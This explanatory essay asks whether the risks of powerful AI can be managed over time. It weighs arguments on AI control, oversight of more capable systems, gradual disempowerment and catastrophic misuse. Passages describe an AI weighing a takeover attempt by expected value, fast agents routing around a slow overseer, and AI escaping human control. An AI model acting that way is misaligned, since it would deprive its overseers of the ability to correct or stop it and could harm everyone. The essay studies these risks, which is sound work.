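# Can the risks of powerful AI be managed over time, or is some power unmanageable?

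## What it means to manage the risks of powerful AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing programs or proving theorems. Researchers call the most capable general systems at any given time frontier models. Several companies that build them say they are aiming for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many experts, including some who work at those companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They disagree about how the danger will change over time. Some expect engineering, experience and institutions to reduce it as AI grows more capable. Others hold that nobody can manage certain kinds of power, so neither waiting nor better engineering would help. There are also several positions between these two.

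On Lex Fridman's podcast, Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, argued that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and can be managed through gradual development, with countermeasures along the way. Another guest, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the guests' arguments into premises, including those behind 209 conclusions about existential risk. It found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The other guests' disagreements about existential risk were also mostly about causes and forecasts.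 One podcast is a narrow sample, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, but the finding suggests that evidence could help resolve much of the dispute, provided that both sides mean the same thing by "manage".

### Capability, power and control

An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone asks or allows it to try. Its power is its ability to cause large effects in the world, which depends on access, resources and authority as well as capability. A model that can find flaws in an electricity grid's software has power over the grid only if it, or someone using it, can reach the network and exploit those flaws before an operator cuts the connection. A crude program with authority to launch missiles has a great deal of power despite having very little capability.

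The risks also depend on who holds the power. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how much power a superintelligent system would confer "either to its user, or to itself". His example of a dangerous user is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. A perfectly obedient system would serve such a group well. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, therefore addresses the power a system might exercise for itself, but not what users do with the power it gives them.

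*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division in expert opinion. Supporters of the "dominance" doctrine expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others, and assume that its operators will keep the system under control. Supporters of the "extinction" doctrine expect AI to develop at much the same pace and become roughly as powerful, but think people will lose control of it. A "replacement" camp expects AI to take over many human tasks without producing either outcome.

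A risk is manageable if people can keep it below a stated tolerable level by finding and correcting errors before they do irreversible harm. The level needs to be stated because no technology is free of risk. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its risk is manageable, if one would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year and the other would accept one in a thousand.

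The rest of the definition concerns control, a word that writers on AI often leave undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to change those goals later, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must also have goals that agree well enough with their own. On this account, control is a matter of degree and differs from one party to another. A company may have firm control of its model while the public loses control of things it cares about. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they depend on. The useful sense of "loss of control" here is the narrower one found in most discussions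 of AI risk, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

### Three senses of "unmanageable"

People who call a risk unmanageable may have a proof in mind. A theorem can show that no procedure will ever do a certain thing, however much money or time is available. But a proof that no method can certify every possible program as safe would not rule out a method that keeps the risk from one particular system at a tolerable level. Whether a risk is manageable also depends heavily on the standard of success. Yampolskiy's target, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, is a permanent guarantee, which he compares to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Keeping risk at a tolerable level is an easier standard to meet, though perhaps not much easier when the risk is extinction.

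Others mean that lasting features of the situation, rather than a theorem, rule out success. Attack may stay cheaper than defence, or every agreement to hold back may fail because of competition. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most or all people, and calls a recipe dominant if it is extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies exist. His extreme case is an easy method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, where the only protection would be to suppress the science that leads to it. He considers this logically possible but implausible, and worries more about self-replicating machines. He also notes that much depends on circumstances, such as whether an effective missile shield is invented before or after the missiles. Anyone who claims that a feature is lasting therefore has the difficult task of showing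 that no order of invention and no institution would change it.

The weakest claim is that present methods fall short or will not be ready by a deadline. This is the core of the extinction doctrine as Amadori and colleagues describe it, which holds that techniques for controlling superintelligence are not on track to exist by the time superintelligence does. Such a risk is not manageable yet. A risk is inherently unmanageable only if no feasible design, institution or amount of preparation could make it manageable, and establishing that requires a proof or evidence of a lasting obstacle. A problem that needs fifty years of work and arrives in five may be as deadly as an insoluble one, but a delay of forty-five years would allow time to work on the first and would only postpone the harm from the second.

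### What "over time" requires

Some arithmetic shows how much a claim of safety over time has to include. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of getting through n years is the product

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

The table shows the results for five invented paths. None of the rates is an estimate for AI. "Halving" means that the rate stays level for the stated period and then drops by half.

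| Hazard rate | Chance of getting through 100 years | Chance of getting through for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, fixed | 37% | 0 |
| 1% a year, halving every 10 years | 82% | 82% |
| 1% a year, halving every 50 years | 47% | 37% |
| 10% a year, halving every 10 years | 13% | 13% |
| 1%/t in year t | 95% | 0 |

A fixed yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe, and a falling risk may too. The chance of lasting forever stays above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and no single year is certain to bring disaster. If the risk halves every decade, each decade adds half as much as the one before, so the total is finite. If the risk in year t is 1%/t, the total is 1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit, so catastrophe eventually comes. It does so because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms together, the next eight,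 and so on.

The sum grows very slowly, though. The 1%/t path gives better odds over a century than any other row of the table, and its survival chance drops below the halving path's 82% only after nearly 300 million years. Over any period people plan for, the size of the early hazards matters more than how the curve behaves at infinity. The row that starts at 10% falls just as quickly as the row that starts at 1%, but it leaves a 13% chance of survival because most of the risk comes in the first two decades.

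Ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the annual risk is very low. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, the probability of getting through a decade without one would be about 90%. We would therefore expect a safe decade whether the true risk were 1% a year or a thousandth of that.

Nothing in the formula makes the rate fall as time passes. People may use the time for research, trials and new institutions, or they may make systems more capable and spread them more widely, which can raise the rate. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that societies usually allow most innovation and respond to problems as they appear, as governments did with the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. He grants that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions, with asbestos and leaded petrol among the harder cases. But it assumes that capability grows slowly enough for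 institutions to adapt, and he sees no guarantee that every technological advance will be manageable.

Trials can themselves be dangerous. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The test revealed the designers' error at the same time as the error caused harm. Learning from such failures lowers a hazard rate only while the failures are small enough to survive.

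### Early statements of the worry

The question is about as old as the electronic computer. Around 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as the novelist Samuel Butler had imagined in the nineteenth century.

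John von Neumann, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, worried about power in human hands. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) denied that the crisis of his time came from accidents or errors. He argued that since the eighteenth century, industry had dealt with the tensions it created by spreading over more territory and into larger political units, but the Earth was now running out of room. Faster technology also left less time to respond. Even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry might settle a conflict before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

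In the closing pages of *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann rejected banning the dangerous branches of technology. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy keeps them apart for only perhaps half a decade. A ban would also need a worldwide authority to enforce it, and one that effective could exist only if nations had already settled their differences. Instead, he thought humanity would need "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". That can be very hard to achieve. If a single wrong decision were fatal, a hundred decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, would all be right only 37% of the time, as the first row of the table shows. But people can usually repair a mistake in a small decision. Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that humanity had passed similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

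Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but he feared they would do so only after the machine had finished its task. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew on programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Control depends on feedback, so an off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared an operator who cannot keep up to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signal about his body's position.

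Wiener also saw why trial and error might fail. A machine that learned to direct a nuclear war could not learn from real ones, because humanity would probably be wiped out before it had seen enough of them. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. He advised that understanding should keep pace with performance, and that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure of the purpose they have put into the machine. Wiener's warning is about gaining that understanding in time. Von Neumann's comes closer to a claim about lasting features of the world, because the danger he described would remain even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

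### Capability in late 2026

In 2025 Amadori and colleagues cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was three and a half minutes. By May 2026 the figure for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not be used to measure longer times reliably. In November 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, while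 working with Claude. Nobody had verified the proof at the time, and a valid proof would be evidence of capability but would not bear directly on power. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and so has a stake in the matter, responded that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that no superintelligence is coming and that the risk lies with the people who control the software.

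## The view that people cannot control systems far more capable than themselves

Wiener's operator loses control because he finds out too late what his machine has done. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He believes that anyone in charge of a superintelligence would also find out too late, however good their instruments. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that humanity is on track to build systems that people could not control, even if the systems' goals were good.

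In his view, control is meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. These five abilities depend on one another. Someone who cannot understand the system's plan will not know which step to override. A working off switch does little good once hospitals and power grids rely on the system, because shutting it down would itself be a disaster.

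Aguirre separates control from safety. On the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), he pointed out that parents try hard to keep their children safe but do not take orders from them, while employees may obey a chief executive and disagree with her about nearly everything. He does not expect anyone to control a true superintelligence, so he thinks human survival would probably depend on whether the system cared about people. He hopes such a system is possible but fears it may not be. Even if a superintelligence did care about people, it might keep them safe and prosperous without leaving them in charge.

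### A contest against a stronger player

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), gives the reason that an agent with almost any goal does better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. He notes that corporations set out to make a profit, but some end up seeking political power to weaken regulation, or undermining research that shows the harm they do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contrasts such agents with ordinary accidents. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an agent that wanted power would look for gaps in people's defences and adapt when they closed one. Aguirre thinks that if the agent were also faster and a better strategist than people, whatever restrictions they started with would fail.

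Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* identifies a weak point in this argument. Classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the system has to consider what it would lose by failing. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, its life under human control at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. People could stay in control by keeping that chance low and the system's life under human control tolerable, much as states do with generals who could stage a coup. But the chance of success grows with capability, and overseers who cannot roughly judge what the system can do will not notice when the deterrent stops working.

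If nobody can control a far more capable agent, an AI system would also have trouble controlling a far more capable successor. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which must decide whether to switch on a second AI that would accumulate power. The second AI would take all the resources and return none, so the first leaves it off. In this model, the control problem restrains runaway self-improvement. That restraint fails if the first AI knows how to give its successor the same goals, which people do not know how to do. It is also irrelevant while companies switch on the successors themselves.

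### The slow chief executive

In his second argument, Aguirre assumes, for the sake of argument, that alignment has worked perfectly. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 of the speed of her rapidly expanding company, so that a year for the company is about a week for her. If she works ordinary office hours, she has about 40 hours to supervise the whole year, or less than ten minutes for each of the company's working days. If she sleeps on a question for eight hours, her staff wait nearly 17 days for the answer. If she leaves at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday, more than four months pass at the company. If the company doubles in size every year, it doubles about every week from her perspective.

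She can lose control of this company even if her staff are loyal. They have a factory to open, so they guess what she would have wanted, and they usually guess well. They condense a month of work into a page and set up a committee to decide matters when she is absent, which is nearly always. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes the company developing well-meaning ways to "route around" her and moving as much authority as it can to people who can act in real time. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the story "quite persuasive". She formally keeps all five of Aguirre's powers. She can still announce a new strategy, but her staff decide what it means in practice, and the factory is already making cars by the time she vetoes it.

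On Clearer Thinking, Aguirre imagined being an employee who worked a thousand times faster than his boss, wanted to do a good job and had been told to invent a fusion reactor. He would soon need to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. Waiting for a reply would take so long at his speed that he would probably decide for himself. He concluded that autonomy and control are almost opposites, since autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input and control requires that input.

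Some speed can be traded for human oversight, though. If a system that does 50 hours of human work in an hour has to stop for an hour of human review after every hour it runs, its output falls by half, but it is still 25 times as fast as a person. The value of the review depends on how much easier the work is to check than to do. An hour may be plenty to check a solved crossword that took days to set, but it may be too short even to understand a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals.

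Aguirre thinks the gap in complexity would be worse than the gap in speed. In *Keep the Future Human*, he compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws might require it to do what the fern wants, but they differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would mean nothing. He cites the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a controller needs roughly as many dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

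Ashby's law is a weaker obstacle to control than it sounds, because it concerns only the outcomes that the controller cares about. If 1,000 different disturbances can strike a system and its controller has 10 responses, the controller cannot in general narrow the results to fewer than 100. This is a problem only if fewer than 100 results are acceptable. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees with a single switch, although the air contains more molecules than anyone could track. The researcher Laurynas Adomaitis similarly argues that controlling AI requires signals good enough to act on, not a view of every detail. He describes a group of AI agents that worked for two weeks on a large piece of software. When every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin, the agents got stuck in loops, and they made progress only once they were allowed to be imperfect.

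A thermostat works because its thermometer is accurate and the air has no intent to mislead it. A person supervising a superintelligence would have to choose which signals to watch and would probably need the system's help to interpret them. If she cannot tell an accurate summary from a misleading one, having a short summary makes supervision no easier than having the full record.

### Boards, deputies and other ways of supervising experts

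People already direct others who know far more than they do. Few members of a hospital's board could perform an operation, yet the board sets the surgeons' budget and can dismiss them. It can do this because it can see whether patients survive, it can rely on other surgeons to review the records, and a surgeon who lies may lose her licence.

*High level hopes for AI alignment* quotes an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old boy inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run the company and look after him as a parent would. Legally he has all the powers of a board, and perhaps more. But a crook could interview as well as an honest manager, or better, and the boy wouldn't know which references to believe. If he hires badly, he may not find out until the money is gone, and by then the new chief executive will have chosen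 all the boy's advisers.

The gap in ability differs across these analogies. The slow executive could judge any decision if she had the time, the child can judge a few, and the fern can judge none. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the comparison by imagining humans serving ants. He suggests that people who work on alignment may implicitly have in mind a situation quite different from one in which AI is to us as we are to ants. Much of the disagreement about control is over which of these gaps is closest to the real one, and analogies can't settle that.

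The slow executive might also hire deputies who work as fast as her staff, and the leading companies' plans include something similar. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the companies intend to train good character into their models, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

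Irving illustrates the hopeful case with Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators leave for a snack and called the vote when those who remained favoured him. A second Johnson on the other side could have told everyone what he was doing, and the senators could have changed the rule. In the same way, people might set capable AI systems to expose each other's tricks. This works only if the senators can recognise the trick once someone has pointed it out. If it were hidden in a million lines of code, they would hear two brilliant people contradict each other, with no way to tell who was right. The two Johnsons might also have more to gain by working together.

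Irving expects a "phase shift" as models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all existing experiments predate it. He recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team taught it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over to the new task, and the team could tell only because anyone can recognise a racist poem.

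Aguirre is harsher about using each generation of AI to align the next. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a fern that charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step may seem to go well, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its executives happen to care about ferns. The story is unfair to people in one respect, since they can examine at least the first few links in the chain and a fern can't examine any. They would still have to trust the later links, which they couldn't judge for themselves.

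### Losing influence without a revolt

The third argument in *Control Inversion* is that competition wears down whatever safeguards people manage to build. The system that stops for review runs 25 times as fast as a person, while a rival's system that never stops runs 50 times as fast. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman says companies run by AI might outpace those run by people, because AI systems think faster and are easier to manage. He thinks the same could happen to armies and governments. Aguirre notes that students and programmers already use AI because others do. He expects executives and commanders to follow, taking advice that repeatedly proves good until their part in the decision is to click "yes, go ahead".

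Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile machine. Part of that influence comes from firms needing workers and customers, and governments needing taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some leverage even where the law gives them little. That leverage weakens as AI takes over the work. Losses in one area can also deepen losses in another, since wealth that no longer depends on human labour can still buy political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would require international coordination and comprehensive regulation as well as new research.

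This argument rests on a mechanism, and history offers hints on both sides. Political scientists have long suspected that oil revenue lets governments ignore their citizens, though they disagree about how strong the effect is. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Pensioners also have working children, and the officials who pay their pensions expect to grow old themselves. It is hard to say how much influence pensioners would keep if those officials were machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence declines. If the institutions that people depend on were failing, they might also stop delivering the chips and electricity that AI depends on. That would limit the process, though people might suffer from the failure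 too.

A more optimistic reply is that people can delegate work without giving up authority. The newsletter Understanding AI expects that generals will still decide which part of the battlefield to enter and what to attack, while AI takes over tactical decisions, much as Waymo's cars already steer themselves from second to second. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) helps to make this division precise by distinguishing control, which acts before or during an operation, from oversight, which includes setting policy and reviewing what happened afterwards. A city council can oversee its buses without controlling each one, by setting the routes, reading the accident reports and replacing the operator.

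One reader of Understanding AI objected that the reply depends on an unstated assumption that AI will not cross a certain limit. If AI also becomes better at strategy, an army that keeps its generals in charge of strategy will be at a disadvantage. Review after the event comes too late for harm that nobody can undo. If the council cannot tell a good bus service from a bad one, or reads only the operator's own reports, it cannot make effective use of the authority it still has.

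### The concession in *Control Inversion*

Aguirre concludes from these arguments that as AI becomes more general and autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb" power rather than grant it. A tool adds to what its owner can do. The slow executive's company can do far more than she could alone, but it acts less and less at her direction. Aguirre therefore argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because winning would only determine who releases an uncontrollable power.

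He grants that a technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory. Developers would build formally verified systems with extreme care and expand their capability gradually, which he says would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. Formally verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification. A simple program can check such a proof even if only a genius or a superintelligence could have found it, so in this case the weaker party can judge the stronger one's work.

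The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work in this direction. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposes using frontier AI to help build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits for a given application. The hard part is writing the specification, because a proof covers only what the specification includes. Engineers can state what it means for a grid's voltage to stay within bounds, but no one has specified what it means for a society to remain under human direction.

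The concession changes Aguirre's claim. In *Keep the Future Human* he writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and a footnote explains that he chose "approaches" partly because he holds out hope for systems with provable safety properties. If a technical solution is possible but competition keeps people from pursuing it, the risk is unmanageable on the present course rather than inherently.

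### Yampolskiy and the perpetual safety machine

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy concludes that researchers can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less is inadequate when humanity's existence is at stake. He regards confinement, tripwires and off switches as temporary measures at best. His evidence comes from several fields and includes theorems about what no computer program can decide. He also appeals to the burden of proof, arguing that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before investing in it and that nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence.

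But the lack of a proof that a problem can be solved does not show that it can't be, and Yampolskiy himself writes that the status of the control problem is not known with any confidence. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, who objects that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

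Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a way to control it would also work for easier cases. If it cannot be controlled, less capable systems still might be. He agrees that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the systems in between for later work. The hardest case would not arise if people could stop at one of these intermediate systems, but he expects technological progress to make it unavoidable eventually.

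Yampolskiy compares keeping an AI system safe through every new version to perpetual motion. In a 2024 remark quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he says that developers are promising a "perpetual safety device", which guarantees that each version will be "just as safe" as the last. The post adds a reason to doubt this promise. A machine that keeps learning keeps changing itself, and if only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe, it can be expected to leave them eventually.

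If each new version of a system is only as safe as the last, the fixed risk eventually brings catastrophe. But a lasting chance of failure does not have to end in failure if the risk falls fast enough, as it does when it halves with each version. Physics rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, but no known law prevents the risk from shrinking from one version to the next.

Constant learning makes the condition harder to meet. A system that changes itself 1,000 times a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each time, has about a 31% chance of disaster in its first year. If the number of changes doubles every year, the risk per change has to fall by more than half every year to bring the yearly total down. If the risk per change falls each year to a quarter of the previous year's level, the chance of never having a disaster is about 48%. Better checks might reduce the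 risk enough, or people might allow fewer changes. In both cases somebody has to be able to tell whether the risk is falling, and if the system has become far more capable than its overseers, they may have to rely on what it tells them.

Any real system would surely carry some small risk, but a risk of one in a billion a year would leave a 99.9999% chance of getting through the next thousand years, which most people would call safe. Over an unlimited time, the argument also counts against every alternative because, as a commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* points out, the chance of humanity destroying itself accumulates whichever route it takes. To show that people should never build superintelligence, Yampolskiy would need to show that it adds more risk than it removes over some period they care about. The comparison with perpetual motion gives no estimate of either amount.

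## The view that the danger is the power itself, whoever holds it

Nielsen thinks that even if Yampolskiy is wrong and people learn to control a superintelligence permanently, they would still be in danger from what it enabled them to do. He makes this argument in an April 2025 talk and a postscript he added that June, and calls the mistake of equating control with safety the "AI control fallacy". He treats the possibility of machines escaping control as one case of a wider problem, the destructive power that a superintelligence would confer. He thinks loss of control gets so much attention that people who find it far-fetched dismiss the wider problem as well.

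### From deeper understanding to catastrophe

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature enables both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the dangers. In *Which Future?* he makes the same point about biology. Doctors already use altered viruses to deliver gene therapies, and researchers can improve these treatments only by learning what makes a virus spread, cause harm or evade the immune system. Someone who can adjust those properties to help a patient can often adjust them to do harm.

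He then supposes that nature contains recipes for ruin, meaning cheap ways to kill most people, though he knows of none today. His candidates include engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria, a hypothetical form of life that some scientists working towards it have publicly renounced. Nielsen argues that something cheap can do immense harm, though many people feel it can't. His example is fire, which one person can start for nothing and which can destroy billions of dollars' worth of property.

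The argument depends heavily on this step, which Nielsen admits he cannot prove. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* gives two reasons why proof is hard to find. If people can already describe a way to cause catastrophe, they did not need a superintelligence to find it, and anyone who knows of one has good reason to keep quiet. This may explain the lack of evidence, but a sceptic can reasonably remain unconvinced without it. Nielsen compares the dispute to climate science early in the twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models took about another half-century to develop.

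If recipes for catastrophe exist, a superintelligence would probably find them sooner than people would. Discoveries that might have taken people centuries, or that they might never have made, could come within years. The superintelligence would also reduce the skill needed to use them. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and by one historian's estimate the police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked.

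Training one AI system to refuse dangerous requests does not stop someone else from building a system that answers them. Armies, some scientists and some open-source developers will want systems that answer questions consumer products refuse. Nielsen sees a lasting asymmetry here. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that anyone can pursue alone, while a safe system needs guardrails that people have to agree on and keep revising. Somebody will therefore probably build systems without guardrails, but those systems may be less capable than the guarded ones, because training a frontier model is expensive. If the guarded systems are a few years ahead, that might be enough time to prepare defences.

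Nielsen concludes from these premises that alignment is only a subsidiary goal. He thinks alignment research has gone wrong in the same way as a swimmer who may need stronger arms but does nothing except lift weights, and so becomes a worse swimmer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped set off the race to superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

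The rest of the argument doesn't give that last claim enough support. Alignment research may both speed up AI and prevent a machine takeover, and Nielsen estimates neither effect. He agrees that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned. He complains that companies will pay for alignment anyway, because it makes their products more attractive, while few people will pay for the defences and institutions that the rest of society needs.

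### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Nielsen's recipes for ruin are a variation on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck more than wisdom. He adds that people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

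He illustrates a black ball by imagining that a nuclear explosion had required only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. The physicists who discovered this could have tried to keep it secret, but others would have worked it out. Governments could have tried to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. In his more optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance.

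The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual who prepares a forbidden act, countries cannot reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

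Bostrom's black ball does not have to be cheap. He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring devastation.

| Vulnerability | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Destruction is so easy that a few people with unusual motives are enough | "Easy nukes" made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a hugely destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
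| Type 2b | A great many people gain from actions that each do slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

Police who caught every terrorist could protect a city from easy nukes, but they couldn't stop two governments from going to war because each feared the other would strike first. Preventing that would take a reliable agreement between the governments, which would do little to stop a lone terrorist. A recipe for ruin belongs in the first row. A race to build superintelligence could belong in the second, if each competitor knew the project might end in disaster but was more afraid that a rival would succeed.

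### How the risk grows with access

Suppose that each person with access to some technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. That chance combines the probability that the person wants to, that the attempt works and that nobody stops it. If N people have access and act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

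The middle column of the table shows the results. The last column shows what they would be if better screening halved each person's chance.

| People with access | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if each person's chance is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

If 10,000 people hold the power, the risk of catastrophe is about 1% a year, which leaves a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. If ten million hold it, a catastrophe in the first year is nearly certain, and halving each person's chance of causing one hardly helps. Screening would have to make each person a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe to bring the yearly risk back to 1%.

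The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but people with the necessary motive may not be much rarer than that. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction despite any threat of punishment. His figure is a share of the population rather than a yearly chance, and most of those people would probably fail.

He also estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from easy destruction by only 5% or 10%. In the first row of the table, by contrast, halving each person's chance halves the risk. The reduction here is smaller because Bostrom does not know how many such people a disaster would require, which could be one or many thousands. Suppose the required number could fall anywhere in a 10,000-fold range, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people then makes a difference only if the required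 number falls between the old total and the new one, and a factor of two covers about 7.5% of that range, measured in tenfold steps.

The figures in the table apply only if the technology exists and works. If the chance that any recipe for ruin is possible is only one in ten, giving ten million people the means to look for one produces a risk of about 10%, not near certainty. The arithmetic cannot settle the argument between Nielsen and people who doubt that such recipes exist, but it does show that if one exists, the number of people who can use it may matter more than how decent most of them are.

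### How much AI helps novices so far

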